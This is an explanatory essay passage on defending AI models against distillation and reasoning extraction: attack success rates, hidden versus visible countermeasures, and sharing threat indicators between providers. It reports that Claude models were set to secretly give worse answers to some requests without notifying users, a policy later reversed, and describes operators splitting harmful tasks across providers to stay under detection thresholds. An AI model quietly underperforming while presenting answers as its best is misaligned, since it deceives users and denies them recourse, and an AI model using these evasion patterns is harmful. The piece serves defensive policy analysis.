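The 90 to 99% figure covers extracted reasoning, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary answers the operators copied. It can also include only extraction that Anthropic knows about, so if some operators switched to a method Anthropic can't see, the measured amount would fall even though they were still extracting reasoning. Nor does the figure measure recall, or how many people obtained help with weapons or hacking.

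An operator with only summaries of a model's reasoning would still get a capable copy, though a substantially weaker one. In an Anthropic test described by 许, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

OpenAI tested its newer defences with six AI models that tried to extract protected reasoning. 新智元 reports that the six models' average success rate at getting reasoning from a previous turn of the conversation fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The test compared two different models, so the new defences may not explain the whole improvement.

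A fall from 54% to 0.2% means 270 times fewer successes for the same number of attempts, which would badly hurt a campaign that needs millions of examples. But someone who needs only one success would have about an 86% chance of getting it in 1,000 independent attempts at 0.2% each. The provider would still have to notice and stop the repeated attempts.

Neither company's figures show that it can stop an operator from splitting up a harmful task. Such an operator can use the model's ordinary answers and doesn't need its hidden reasoning.

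### Countermeasures that customers can't see

A provider can also give suspected attackers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models would give less useful answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user.

Anthropic reversed the policy in June 2026 after what *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) called a "huge outcry". The company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

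Under the replacement policy, Claude visibly switches to the older Opus 4.8 when it flags one of these requests, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic already handled hacking and biology requests this way. Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this kind of request.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. An operator who doesn't notice will waste money training on bad data, but their advisory says some operators have sophisticated systems for checking answers and detecting countermeasures. An honest customer probably has no such system and could put the altered answer straight into a product.

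Hidden changes also remove the best chance of correcting a mistake. Suppose a provider secretly degrades answers for 1,000 accounts, of which 14% are hostile. The customers behind the other 860 accounts get worse answers and don't know to appeal. Any complaints they make will probably be about the model's quality.

A better rule is to keep the detection method secret but tell customers when their service changes. The provider can still quietly watch suspicious accounts and delay a ban so that their operator can't tell which request caused it. It shouldn't deliberately give a customer a worse answer and present it as the model's best attempt.

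Anthropic's newer restrictions on reasoning are mostly visible. If a customer edits the protected context, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, continues without the affected reasoning. The API drops reasoning from unlinked accounts without an error, but Anthropic describes this publicly. Some honest developers still have to change their software, and continuing without the reasoning can make a task considerably more expensive.

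### Sharing what one provider finds

A campaign spread across several providers can be too small at each one to recognise. Suppose a task needs five capabilities, and an operator gets two from one provider, two from another and one from a third. If each provider raises an alarm at four, no alarm will go off. Even a perfect detector can't count requests sent to other providers.

Providers can share the methods attackers use or the details of particular accounts. Sharing methods is easier to justify because it needn't identify any customers. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same vulnerability as its own. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared information about the July incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Other providers could then test their own systems even if they had never encountered the operators.

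Account details such as email addresses, payment-card fingerprints, network addresses and the times when traffic moved can reveal where a banned operator goes next. Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, though it doesn't list them. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want model providers to compare activity with cloud platforms and aggregators, which may have customer details that a model provider never receives. Private matching can limit how much each company reveals.

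Shared indicators might not expose the five-part task above. They could show that the same customer used three providers, but someone would still have to compare what the customer obtained from each. Making that comparison for every shared customer would be very intrusive, so it makes more sense after at least one provider has found good evidence of a campaign.

The main objection is that sharing can turn one company's mistake into a ban everywhere. A stolen payment card might identify the victim rather than the thief, and a university's network address might identify thousands of students. A student whose card is on a shared list may not know that the list exists and may have no one to defend them, whereas the Chinese companies that the US agencies accused had a government ministry to defend them.

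Copied accusations can also look like independent evidence. Suppose one provider thinks there is a 20% chance that a customer is hostile (odds of 1 to 4). If a second provider independently suspects the customer, and such suspicions are ten times as common for hostile customers as for benign ones, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or about 71%. But if the second provider suspects the customer only because of the first provider's report, the probability should stay at 20%.

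Every shared indicator should come with its original source, the reason for suspicion, a confidence level and an expiry date. A company that receives one should treat it as a reason to investigate, and ban the customer only if its own evidence supports a ban. The original provider needs to tell every recipient when it corrects a mistake.

Reports to governments need more care because the police may search someone's home or start a case that continues after the provider has reopened the account. A provider should normally report a specific campaign after human review, state how sure it is about each account, and include the evidence for and against the accusation. It shouldn't send a list of everyone above a certain risk score. If there is an immediate threat to life, it may have to report before the review is complete and say what it hasn't yet checked.
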